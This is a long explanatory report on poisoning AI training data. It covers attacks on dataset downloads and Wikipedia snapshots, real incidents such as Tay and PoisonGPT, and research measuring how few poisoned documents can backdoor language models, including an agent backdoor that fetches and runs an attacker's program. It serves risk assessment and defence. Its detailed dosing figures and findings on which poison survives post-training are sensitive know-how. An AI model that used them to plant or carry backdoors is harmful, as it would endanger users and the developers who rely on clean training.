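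An attacker who buys a dataset's expired domains can poison downloads only if people still fetch the images it lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second route affects datasets that contain the content itself, copied at a known time. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and publishes complete copies instead. In 2022, it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would probably be undone before the next copy.

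The copying program went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made shortly before then could enter the copy and would stay there permanently, even if an editor soon removed it from the live page. They call this frontrunning.

The researchers estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits to Wikipedia would get into the English copy. They calculated this from their prediction errors and 18 months of records showing how quickly editors reversed changes, without editing Wikipedia themselves. The figure is best understood as the chance that one edit to a typical article would succeed. Limits on editing and bans would stop anybody from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

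Other languages were often easier targets, with estimates ranging from 0.95% to 25.3% and a median of 8.2%. This is a particular problem for multilingual models because their datasets tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English datasets do.

### What the dataset keepers changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six, including LAION-400M, now come with checksums of the images. The researchers also added an option for verifying these checksums to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

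Checksums stop split-view poisoning if the user turns on the check, but they also reject any image that a site has resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched the originals. LAION-400M's maintainers made the checksums optional for this reason. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no checksums. FaceScrub did have them, but nearly all the third-party programs for downloading it ignored them. The inventory should therefore record whether the firm's own download verified the checksums.

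Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness in Wikipedia's snapshots. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of them from a malicious edit. They also suggested holding each copy back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They say they told Wikipedia about both defences but don't report that it adopted either.

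The conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Both points are fair, and the reviewers' point means that a remedy already exists for anyone who uses a list of links. An ordinary web crawl is harder to protect because it has no earlier trusted copy to compare with.

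### Tay, VirusTotal and PoisonGPT

Those routes were open, but that doesn't mean anyone used them. The best-known case of real attackers changing what a model learned is still Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which went online on 23 March 2016. MITRE attributes the attack to users of the forum 4chan, who coordinated abusive messages and exploited a "repeat after me" command that made the bot echo whatever they typed. Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours.

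MITRE states that Tay went on to produce abusive language unprompted, in conversations with innocent users. This is evidence that the chatbot had learned to be abusive, which echoed insults alone would not show. The incident shows that unreviewed feedback from the public can ruin a chatbot in less than a day. It involved no hidden trigger, and MITRE doesn't say how many messages it took.

VirusTotal is a service where people share suspicious files. In a case that MITRE dates to 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of samples there from one ransomware family. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had made them by running the original through a tool that rewrites programs. Some of the variants wouldn't run, but they still received the family's label.

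This is fairly good evidence that someone put junk into a source that malware detectors learn from. It is weaker evidence that they were trying to poison a detector, because someone testing the rewriting tool could have left similar traces. MITRE lists the case as a real incident by an unknown actor, but its summary cites no published source and reports no measured decline in any detector's performance.

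In a 2023 exercise called PoisonGPT, researchers at Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They did not need to poison any training data. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models, under a name one letter short of the original's. Its accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language differed from the original's by 0.1%, which shows that the edit did little damage elsewhere, though a toxicity test was unlikely to catch a false claim about the moon landing. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers disclosed what they had done. The exercise showed that a hub would host such a model, but not that the model had misled any users.

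### Pravda, and the difference between searching and training

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, reports that a study published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to reproduce Russian propaganda. It also reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite the network's domains.

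A chatbot that links to a page has most likely just fetched it, so a citation is mainly evidence about search, though people often discuss these findings as training-data poisoning. If the chatbot did fetch the page, the operator can end the problem by blocking the domain.

People easily confuse poisoned training data with false pages that a chatbot finds by searching. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a joke web page that falsely ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests that they found the page by searching, because developers don't normally collect a new corpus, train on it and release the result within a day.

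To test whether Pravda had affected training, a researcher could turn off a chatbot's search and ask about a false claim that appears only on the network's pages, then ask an older model whose training data predates the claim. If only the newer model repeated it, that would be good evidence that training was responsible. Finding the pages in a public crawl would be weaker evidence, since it would show only that a model could have trained on them. ExecutiveGov doesn't describe either kind of test.

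None of this rules out an effect on training. Crawlers can collect the pages from the open web, so a developer who uses web data should treat Pravda as a party known to add content to one of its data sources, though the effect on the model's weights is unknown.

### Poisoning as protest

In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect material meant to damage their models. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If that is true, some of the people in the inventory's web-crawl row also belong in its insider row, and they may know which filters their material has to pass. Futurism describes the damage to the models only as theoretically possible.

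Poison Fountain is part of a wider movement. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to flood the web with misleading AI-generated text or upload corrupted files for future models to train on. It argues that commercial systems are hard to poison because companies filter and review their data, and that models for hospitals or banks may be easier targets because they use narrower datasets and have fewer security checks. Both claims are plausible, but TechRadar gives no measurements for either.

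Supporters of data poisoning as protest like to cite the finding that 250 documents can be enough. For example, an article reposted on SoylentNews, which presents poisoning as a possible form of civil disobedience, says that 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of any size. In the experiment behind that number, by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents all taught the same association between one trigger and one payload. If 250 protesters each published a different falsehood, they would not be repeating that experiment, because only one document would support each falsehood, and clean pages on the same subject would often contradict it.

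Nightshade lets artists alter an image in ways that people barely notice but that give AI models trouble learning from it. This resembles clean-label poisoning, because the picture still matches its caption. A crawler can still collect an altered image and a developer can still train on it, so the SoylentNews article overstates the effect when it says that Nightshade and a similar tool, Glaze, make images that can't be used as training data. TechRadar reports that artists have embraced tools like Nightshade, but that isn't evidence that any commercial image generator has got worse.

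For a developer, protest poisoning differs from a criminal's attack mainly in its motive, which the developer can address by licensing artists' work. Artists who have licensed their work for training have little reason to alter it. The legal position of protesters is less clear. According to the SoylentNews article, US or UK computer misuse laws may apply to them, while the EU's AI Act requires developers to take appropriate measures to prevent and detect poisoning.

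### Malware in a model file

Reports of "malicious models" often concern ordinary malware. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to a public code repository under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. For five days, people who installed the preview version of PyTorch on Linux could get the malicious package instead of the real component, and it stole files and system information from their computers. MITRE lists this as a real incident, but the attack didn't affect what any model learned.

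In May 2026, researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. An attacker can therefore get a bad file in front of many users, which is useful to know when filling in the row for downloaded models. Vectra AI's guide cites this finding, among other evidence, to support its claim that the threat of data poisoning is no longer theoretical, but the finding doesn't show that anyone has poisoned the weights in such a file.

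A malware scan can't show whether a model's weights contain a backdoor. The scanner looks for the instructions that malware must contain, but poisoned weights are numbers like any others, and they can be stored in a file format that can't run code.

### Has anyone backdoored a production language model?

A confirmed case would need evidence that a production language model had a hidden, triggered behaviour and that someone had deliberately trained it in to do harm. None of the cases above meets that standard. Consistent with this, MITRE's July 2026 catalogue still labels Poison AI Model as Demonstrated, the label for exercises, not Realized. But the catalogue relies on what people report rather than on tests of deployed models for backdoors.

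Trend Micro says a case study it submitted to ATLAS is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" against a model hosted in the cloud. That description doesn't establish that the model was a language model or that an attacker had trained a backdoor into it, so it can't count as a confirmed case without more detail. Vectra AI looked for figures on how often poisoning happens and found none in the analyst reports and surveys it checked.

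Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks, but only for split-view poisoning in two image datasets. They looked for domains that had changed owners and were now serving different images. They found one in CC3M, which belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement, and none in LAION-400M.

The LAION search also shows how hard such attacks are to find. By August 2022, 183 million of the dataset's images had changed, presumably nearly all for innocent reasons. The researchers inspected only a few thousand of the 5.6 million domains. Nobody had kept the original files, so they also had to rely on a similarity score, which an attacker could design an image to pass.

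A lack of public reports is more reassuring if the public would be likely to hear of an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that somebody has backdoored a widely used language model. If such an attack had a 90% chance of becoming public, hearing nothing should reduce the estimate to about 2%. If it had only a 10% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

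For a backdoor with a rare trigger, the second figure is probably closer. Ordinary tests miss it, and until the attacker uses it there are no victims to complain. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, and a company that found a backdoor in its own model would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Crude damage is easier to notice. Tay's failure was public within a day, so the lack of similar stories about today's models is decent evidence that nobody has done the same to them.

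The lack of reported attacks may also partly reflect a real lack of attacks, because attackers have easier ways to make money. MITRE describes exposed installations of Ray, software that spreads AI workloads across many computers, where researchers found credentials that would have let an intruder replace a company's models on Hugging Face. The researchers found evidence of cryptocurrency mining. Mining pays immediately, while a backdoor pays only if the victim deploys the model and the attacker can profit from the payload. This reasoning applies less to a firm like the insurer, because a competitor would profit from every biased recommendation. If a source has many writers and no record of changes, the firm shouldn't rate it as safe just because nobody has reported an attack.

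## Judging the risk to pre-training data

Researchers have no confirmed attack to study, so they judge the risk to pre-training by poisoning a corpus themselves, training a model on it and measuring what the model does. They want to know how much poisoned data an attacker needs, and whether its effect lasts through the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents matters as much as the size of that share or number. If an attack needs 0.1% of a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, the attacker has to place 2 billion tokens in it, which is over a million long documents. If it needs 250 documents regardless of the corpus's size, one person could post them in a day, and collecting more clean text doesn't protect the developer.

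### 250 documents and a trigger for gibberish

Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that an earlier study recommended for making the best use of a given amount of computing, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half as many tokens and on twice as many. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

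Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it in a model straight out of pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

To test each model, the researchers gave it 300 openings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, above the study's success threshold of 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

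The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. For the 13B model, the poison rate was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the 600M model, trained on its usual 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of those tokens. That rate was more than 20 times higher, but the attack worked about equally well.

That comparison doesn't fully separate count from rate, because the larger models were also trained on more data. A larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, which could cancel out the effect of the extra clean text. The runs that changed the amount of data but kept the model size the same give cleaner evidence. The poisoning rate varied fourfold across those runs, and the attack was still about equally effective.

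To cover a wider range of rates cheaply, the researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. They used the backdoor that switches from English to German and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. It made little difference when it saw them. Checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway and almost at the end all reached a high ASR after four batches of pure poison. (A batch is the group of examples behind one update of the weights, here 1,024 of them.)

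Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on the poison, as well as enough examples. Poison from the web would normally be spread thinly over the whole training run, which, on this evidence, helps the attacker.

### The same comparison in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with fine-tuning, where datasets are small enough to vary in size by a factor of 100. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The data combined harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals and an equal number of triggered harmful requests with compliant answers. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each test answer complied. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number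 of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had minimal effect on the attack success rate.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. The ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

The dependence on dataset size was weak but not quite zero. For Llama, the researchers fitted the formula

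ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so nobody should use this one to predict what would happen with a billion examples.

Other training choices had much larger effects. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned ones to pass an 80% attack success rate (ASR) at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest (the learning rate sets the size of each weight update). The order of the examples also mattered. When all of Llama's poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean ones afterwards reduced the ASR to nearly zero. The "near-constant" number in the study's title therefore holds only for a fixed payload and training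 recipe.

### Which payloads survive clean post-training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive realistic post-training (SFT followed by preference training or other reinforcement learning), which they call an important open question. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had run such a test a year earlier in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, on five models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters.

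The researchers trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned. Most of the poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. The researchers then used SFT and DPO on clean helpfulness and safety data. They tried four payloads, one of which had no trigger.

| Payload | Trigger | Measure | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with perplexity above 100 | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
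| Repeating the private prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt leaked, best of ten attempts | Survived, and beat a handwritten extraction prompt on models above 1B parameters |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that a safety classifier called unsafe | No measurable increase |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Which of two opposite statements the model finds more probable | Survived |

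The last measure detects a leaning, which is weaker than an open recommendation. A model can assign a slightly higher probability to "brand A is more reliable" than to the reverse and still give a balanced answer when a customer asks. But the bias appeared on questions that the researchers had kept out of the poisoned data, so the models had learned more than the specific sentences in that data.

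Safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests, though the trigger still often made the models produce repetitive or incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer. If so, the attack's failure is little reassurance about stronger models.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that training corrects only the behaviour that its examples elicit. Safety data contains many harmful requests, which elicit compliance, so the model is trained not to comply, and this training generalises to requests with a trigger. Ordinary questions never elicit gibberish, so post-training does not correct it.

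Two other results fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the ASR of GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut Pythia's to almost zero. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO on preferences about harmful requests deactivated a backdoor planted in SFT examples of refusals. In all these cases, the clean data dealt directly with the behaviour the attacker wanted. A developer who doesn't know the payload can't count on such a match. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of backdoors fine-tuned into models, found some that survived safety training.

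Further pre-training on clean text is a weaker remedy. Souly and colleagues inserted five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training and then continued with clean data. The attack success rate fell slowly, but the model quickly stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled the trigger, so for a while the clean training made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the smallest dose of gibberish that would survive post-training. The attack clearly survived from a poison rate of 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, and at 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%. The 420,000 tokens that were enough for Souly and colleagues fall between 1 million and the next dose down, 100,000, so the two studies are consistent, although only Zhang and colleagues' study included post-training. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so we can't tell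 from their results whether the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the data.

They argue that an attacker could poison even 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the open model whose training they copied, and they reason that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia and so poison up to 0.27% of the whole dataset. That figure is almost certainly too high for one attacker, because the 6.5% is really the chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds.

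### A backdoor that acts

A poisoned AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot that prints gibberish, because software carries out what the agent writes. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoning only the pre-training corpus could make an agent run an attacker's program on its user's computer. The payload was a command that fetches the program from an address the attacker controls, so the attacker could change the program long after the model's release.

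They trained Qwen3-architecture models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Post-training, which was clean throughout, consisted of SFT on about 150,000 examples, many of them command-line tasks, then DPO on safety preferences, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

The study compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the attacker doesn't have to plant because the company's employees will type such paths themselves.

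It also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were imitation chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload, much like the poison in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Declarations were ordinary technical prose that stated the rule connecting the trigger and the payload as fact. These are the results for declarations after all post-training, averaged over three seeds.

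| Trigger | Model | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts | Single attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% |

An attempt succeeded if the agent's output contained the payload command. Hu and colleagues prefer the first measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for an agent that thousands of people use, but the second measure is the relevant one for a single user making one request.

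The two columns together also show that the rare trigger's successes were concentrated on a small set of prompts. If every attempt on every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success, 32 attempts would produce at least one success on about 44% of prompts. The measured figure is 10.5%. A tester who tried the right trigger on a few dozen requests could easily miss the backdoor.

Results varied widely between seeds. For the 1.7B model with the ordinary trigger, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, even though they used the same poison and recipe. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable a recipe is.

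Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary triggers are more dangerous than rare ones, but some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from differences in the test prompts. Prompts with the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set up software, and fetching and running a program is a natural way to do that. Prompts with the rare trigger were unrelated tasks, such as finding recently changed files, and the researchers had removed any request to download or install something.

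The controls also covered the rare trigger better. Without that trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs for the same tasks, and clean models never produced the payload on any prompt. But the controls that Hu and colleagues describe don't include setup requests with a different company's name in the path, so the poisoned models may have responded partly to setup requests in general. Such a backdoor would be just as harmful, but easier to discover by accident.

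Demonstrations were much less effective than declarations. In the 4B model they reached 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one, again counting any success in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of replying in a certain way, which clean chats overwrite, while declarations teach a belief about what a situation calls for, which nothing in post-training contradicts. They did not test this explanation directly. Searching for text that looks like a chat transcript would therefore miss the more effective poison.

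Post-training did more to reveal this backdoor than to remove it. For the 4B model and the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's average success rate was 30.2% after pre-training, 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The raw model hadn't yet learned the test's chat format, which SFT taught it. A clean result on a raw model is therefore weak evidence that the finished agent is clean.

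### Testing the claim that only the count matters

The main experiments by Hu and colleagues can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters, because the corpus size is fixed at 100 billion tokens. Halving the number also halves the share.

The same is true of their first set of runs with less poison, which used the 4B model, declarations and the rare trigger. At 0.1%, this seed gave 20.0% in 32 attempts. At 0.01% it gave 0.8%, and at 0.0005% it gave 1.4%. The corresponding figures for single attempts were 4.0%, 0.04% and 0.07%. The lowest rate amounts to

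0.000005 × 100,000,000,000 = 500,000 tokens

in 2,500 short documents. That the smallest dose did slightly better than one 20 times larger is probably noise, since each figure comes from one training run and about 1,000 prompts. What the runs do show is that a trace of the backdoor can survive at this dose, because the same tasks without the trigger gave 0%.

Set beside the other studies, this dose is instructive.

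| Study | Payload | Poisoned tokens | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13B model | Gibberish | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Reliable, measured before post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues, all sizes | Gibberish | 1 million | 0.001% | Clear effect after SFT and DPO |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B model | Running a program | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts, after all post-training |

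Similar amounts of poison produced a reliable backdoor for one payload but a barely detectable effect for another, so neither half a million tokens nor 250 documents is a general threshold.

Hu and colleagues varied the corpus size in some additional runs, using 15 billion tokens for the 0.6B model, 40 billion for the 1.7B and 100 billion for the 4B. In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the final success rate was 0%. This doesn't refute Souly and colleagues' result, because the two experiments differed in several ways. Hu and colleagues' documents were only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them held about an eighth as much poison as Souly and colleagues' 250. Their payload was also harder to learn, and they tested the models after post-training.

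With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B and 0.8% for the 4B. Neither the share of poisoned documents nor their number explains this pattern. The smallest model had the most heavily poisoned corpus, so it should have had the highest success rate if the share decided the outcome. If the number did, the three rates should have been similar, or the largest model's should have been the highest. These were single runs, though, and random variation between seeds could account for much of the pattern.

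The best evidence for the count therefore remains the work of Souly and colleagues, which concerns rare triggers that extra clean text doesn't counteract, as in the counting example. If the trigger is instead a company's name in a file path, a corpus ten times larger will probably contain about ten times as many innocent uses of it, so an attacker may need more poison. Nobody has tested this properly. The additional runs with the ordinary trigger used at most 2,500 documents, and all ended at 0%.

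It is sensible to assume that a few hundred documents could be enough to poison a model with a rare trigger and a simple payload. A developer judging whether one contributor is a threat should therefore ask how many documents that person can place in the corpus, and should not be much reassured if they make up only a small share of it.

### Medical misinformation without a trigger

Biasing a model on a topic is a different problem, because the poisoned text has to compete with accurate text on the same subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues studied this by adding false medical articles to The Pile, a widely used open corpus. The attack used no trigger, so anyone who asked the model about the topic could get a harmful answer.

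The researchers used AI to write 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In the experiment that attracted the most attention, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a passage from the study saying that harmful content rose by 4.8%. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were harmful at this rate and over 10% at a rate ten times higher. The 4.8% increase is the more useful number because it accounts for the harmful answers that a clean model also gives.

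The effect is small compared with a backdoor that works nearly every time, but every user who raises the subject is exposed to it. The poisoned models also matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

Alber and colleagues assumed that the number of poisoned articles needed grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. For a 70B version of Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, they calculated that a similar attack would take 40,000 articles, 20 times as many for a corpus 20 times the size, and cost under $100. Under the count theory, in which the number needed doesn't depend on corpus size, 2,000 would still be enough. They didn't train the larger model to test their assumption, but it is reasonable because a corpus 20 times larger will usually also contain far more accurate text about vaccines.

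As with the false ratings on flood cover, the poisoned share of the text on a topic is probably a better guide to the risk than the poisoned share of the whole corpus. The Pile mentioned each of the 60 medical topics in the study well over 200,000 times on average. In the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, common terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, while the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. An attacker who wanted to misinform people about an obscure medicine would have fewer other mentions of it to compete with, and might succeed with far fewer than 2,000 articles.

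### General damage depends on the rate

An attacker who only wants to make a model worse faces competition from the entire corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether random poison had replaced part of the data, and compared their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poison rate and Δ the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly follow

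Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The count appears nowhere in the formula, and the poison rates were higher than those in the backdoor studies.

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the rate falls. It should be 2, by a simple argument. A small amount of poison moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε. The loss on clean text is flat at its lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small move raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance. Cutting the poison tenfold should therefore cut the damage a hundredfold.

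The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues prove that a problem as smooth as the bowl can't generically produce such an exponent. They propose that a model learns much of what it knows from rare examples. Limiting the influence of extreme examples during training blocks some poison but also some of this information, and the balance between the two changes with the poison rate.

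They worked this out exactly for a simplified regression problem in which a number q describes how common extreme examples are. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data per parameter is fixed, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. With q = 4, these are about 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poison tenfold would reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second. It is still a hypothesis that real language models behave this way for the same reason.

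This is consistent with the 250-document result. Random junk, unlike a hidden trigger, doesn't rely on a rare context that is missing from the clean data, so more clean data dilutes it. A developer therefore can't use one threshold for every kind of poisoning.

### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

The largest model in these pre-training experiments had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. The 11 trillion tokens mentioned earlier for a model with 520 billion parameters are about 42 times as many. 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up about 0.000004% of a corpus that size. That might still be enough, but no experiment comes close to showing it. Souly and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a larger model, but could poison only its fine-tuning data.

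Some public summaries go beyond the data. Two of the researchers wrote on the University of Oxford page for the study by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can create a backdoor regardless of model size or the volume of training data. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, more carefully limited the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The company added, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned*, that it is unclear whether the trend will continue in larger models or apply to more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws in code.

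Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the average success rate rose with model size. That is a reason for concern, but the trend comes from only three model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, and would have to hold across orders of magnitude to apply to frontier models. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size only for prompt leaking. Frontier training also differs because many developers now add a stage between pre-training and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality data. Hu and colleagues note that the effect of this stage on poisoning is unknown. Their payload was also a fixed command. A backdoor that wrote a different subtle flaw into each program would be harder to learn, and possibly harder to remove.

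All the backdoor experiments put the poison straight into the training data. A real attacker has to get it past a crawler and the developer's filters first. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much malicious text survives this process when an attacker posts it in public comment sections, and concludes that the route is feasible. The survival rate determines how much the attacker has to publish. If one document in 20 gets through, for example, an attacker who needs 250 in the corpus has to publish about 5,000.

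To close the gap in scale, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones still work at the end of the pipeline. This would measure how well backdoors survive the developer's real training process, including the stages that academic experiments leave out, but only companies that train models at this scale can do it.

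## Judging the risk to fine-tuning data

An SFT dataset is small enough for one contributor to supply a noticeable part of it. Alpaca, an early open dataset, has 52,000 examples, so each is about 0.002% of the dataset. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a single poisoned document made up about 0.00000065% of the tokens for the 13B model, a share roughly 3,000 times smaller.

The share of poisoned examples can't be the whole explanation, because the number of them mattered far more than the share in the fine-tuning runs too. SFT helps an attacker in other ways. Developers usually go over the dataset several times, so the model trains on each poisoned example repeatedly. SFT also comes late, so less clean training follows to weaken what the model has learned. And an SFT example directly trains the model how to answer a user, whereas a poisoned web page affects chat answers only indirectly.

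### Who can reach the data

Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. An attacker may add examples to the training data, edit the weights, upload data to a commercial fine-tuning service, or publish a poisoned adapter, a small file of extra weights that people download and combine with a model. Most researchers assume the attacker adds examples to the training data.

Data vendors have this access by design. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who works as an annotator and another who publishes a dataset and promotes it until developers adopt it.

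An attacker could also submit poisoned data to a project that accepts open contributions, in the same way as any other contributor. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, pointed out that the academic project Super-NaturalInstructions encouraged anyone to submit data, that Google's FLAN-PaLM combined more than a thousand open datasets, and that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT partly on prompts from users of its website.

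A customer of a fine-tuning service may be an attacker, so the provider has to defend the model. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested OpenAI's service by mixing small amounts of harmful data into harmless text. They got GPT models to refuse fewer than 4% of harmful requests. OpenAI's checks disabled the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned from harmful answers. When the data was politically slanted, the checks blocked GPT-4o mini but allowed a version of GPT-4o that had learned significant bias. A provider knows what to ask when testing for compliance with harmful requests, but it can't list every opinion a customer might train into a model.

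### A trigger phrase that spread across tasks

The early experiments used much smaller models than today's. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half about sentiment and half about toxic language. Five of the datasets contained poisoned examples that linked the phrase "James Bond" with positive labels. The researchers then inserted the phrase into negative texts from 13 classification tasks that the model had never seen, and counted how often the model labeled a text positive or harmless.

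With 100 dirty-label examples, about 2% of the data, the 3B model misclassified 92.8% of the texts. The same number of clean-label examples produced a lower error rate of 55.6%, and 400 raised it to 77.6%. Correcting every false label would therefore have reduced the damage but not prevented it. Accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change. The attack even worked with the phrase "this talentless actor", which the model learned to treat as praise.

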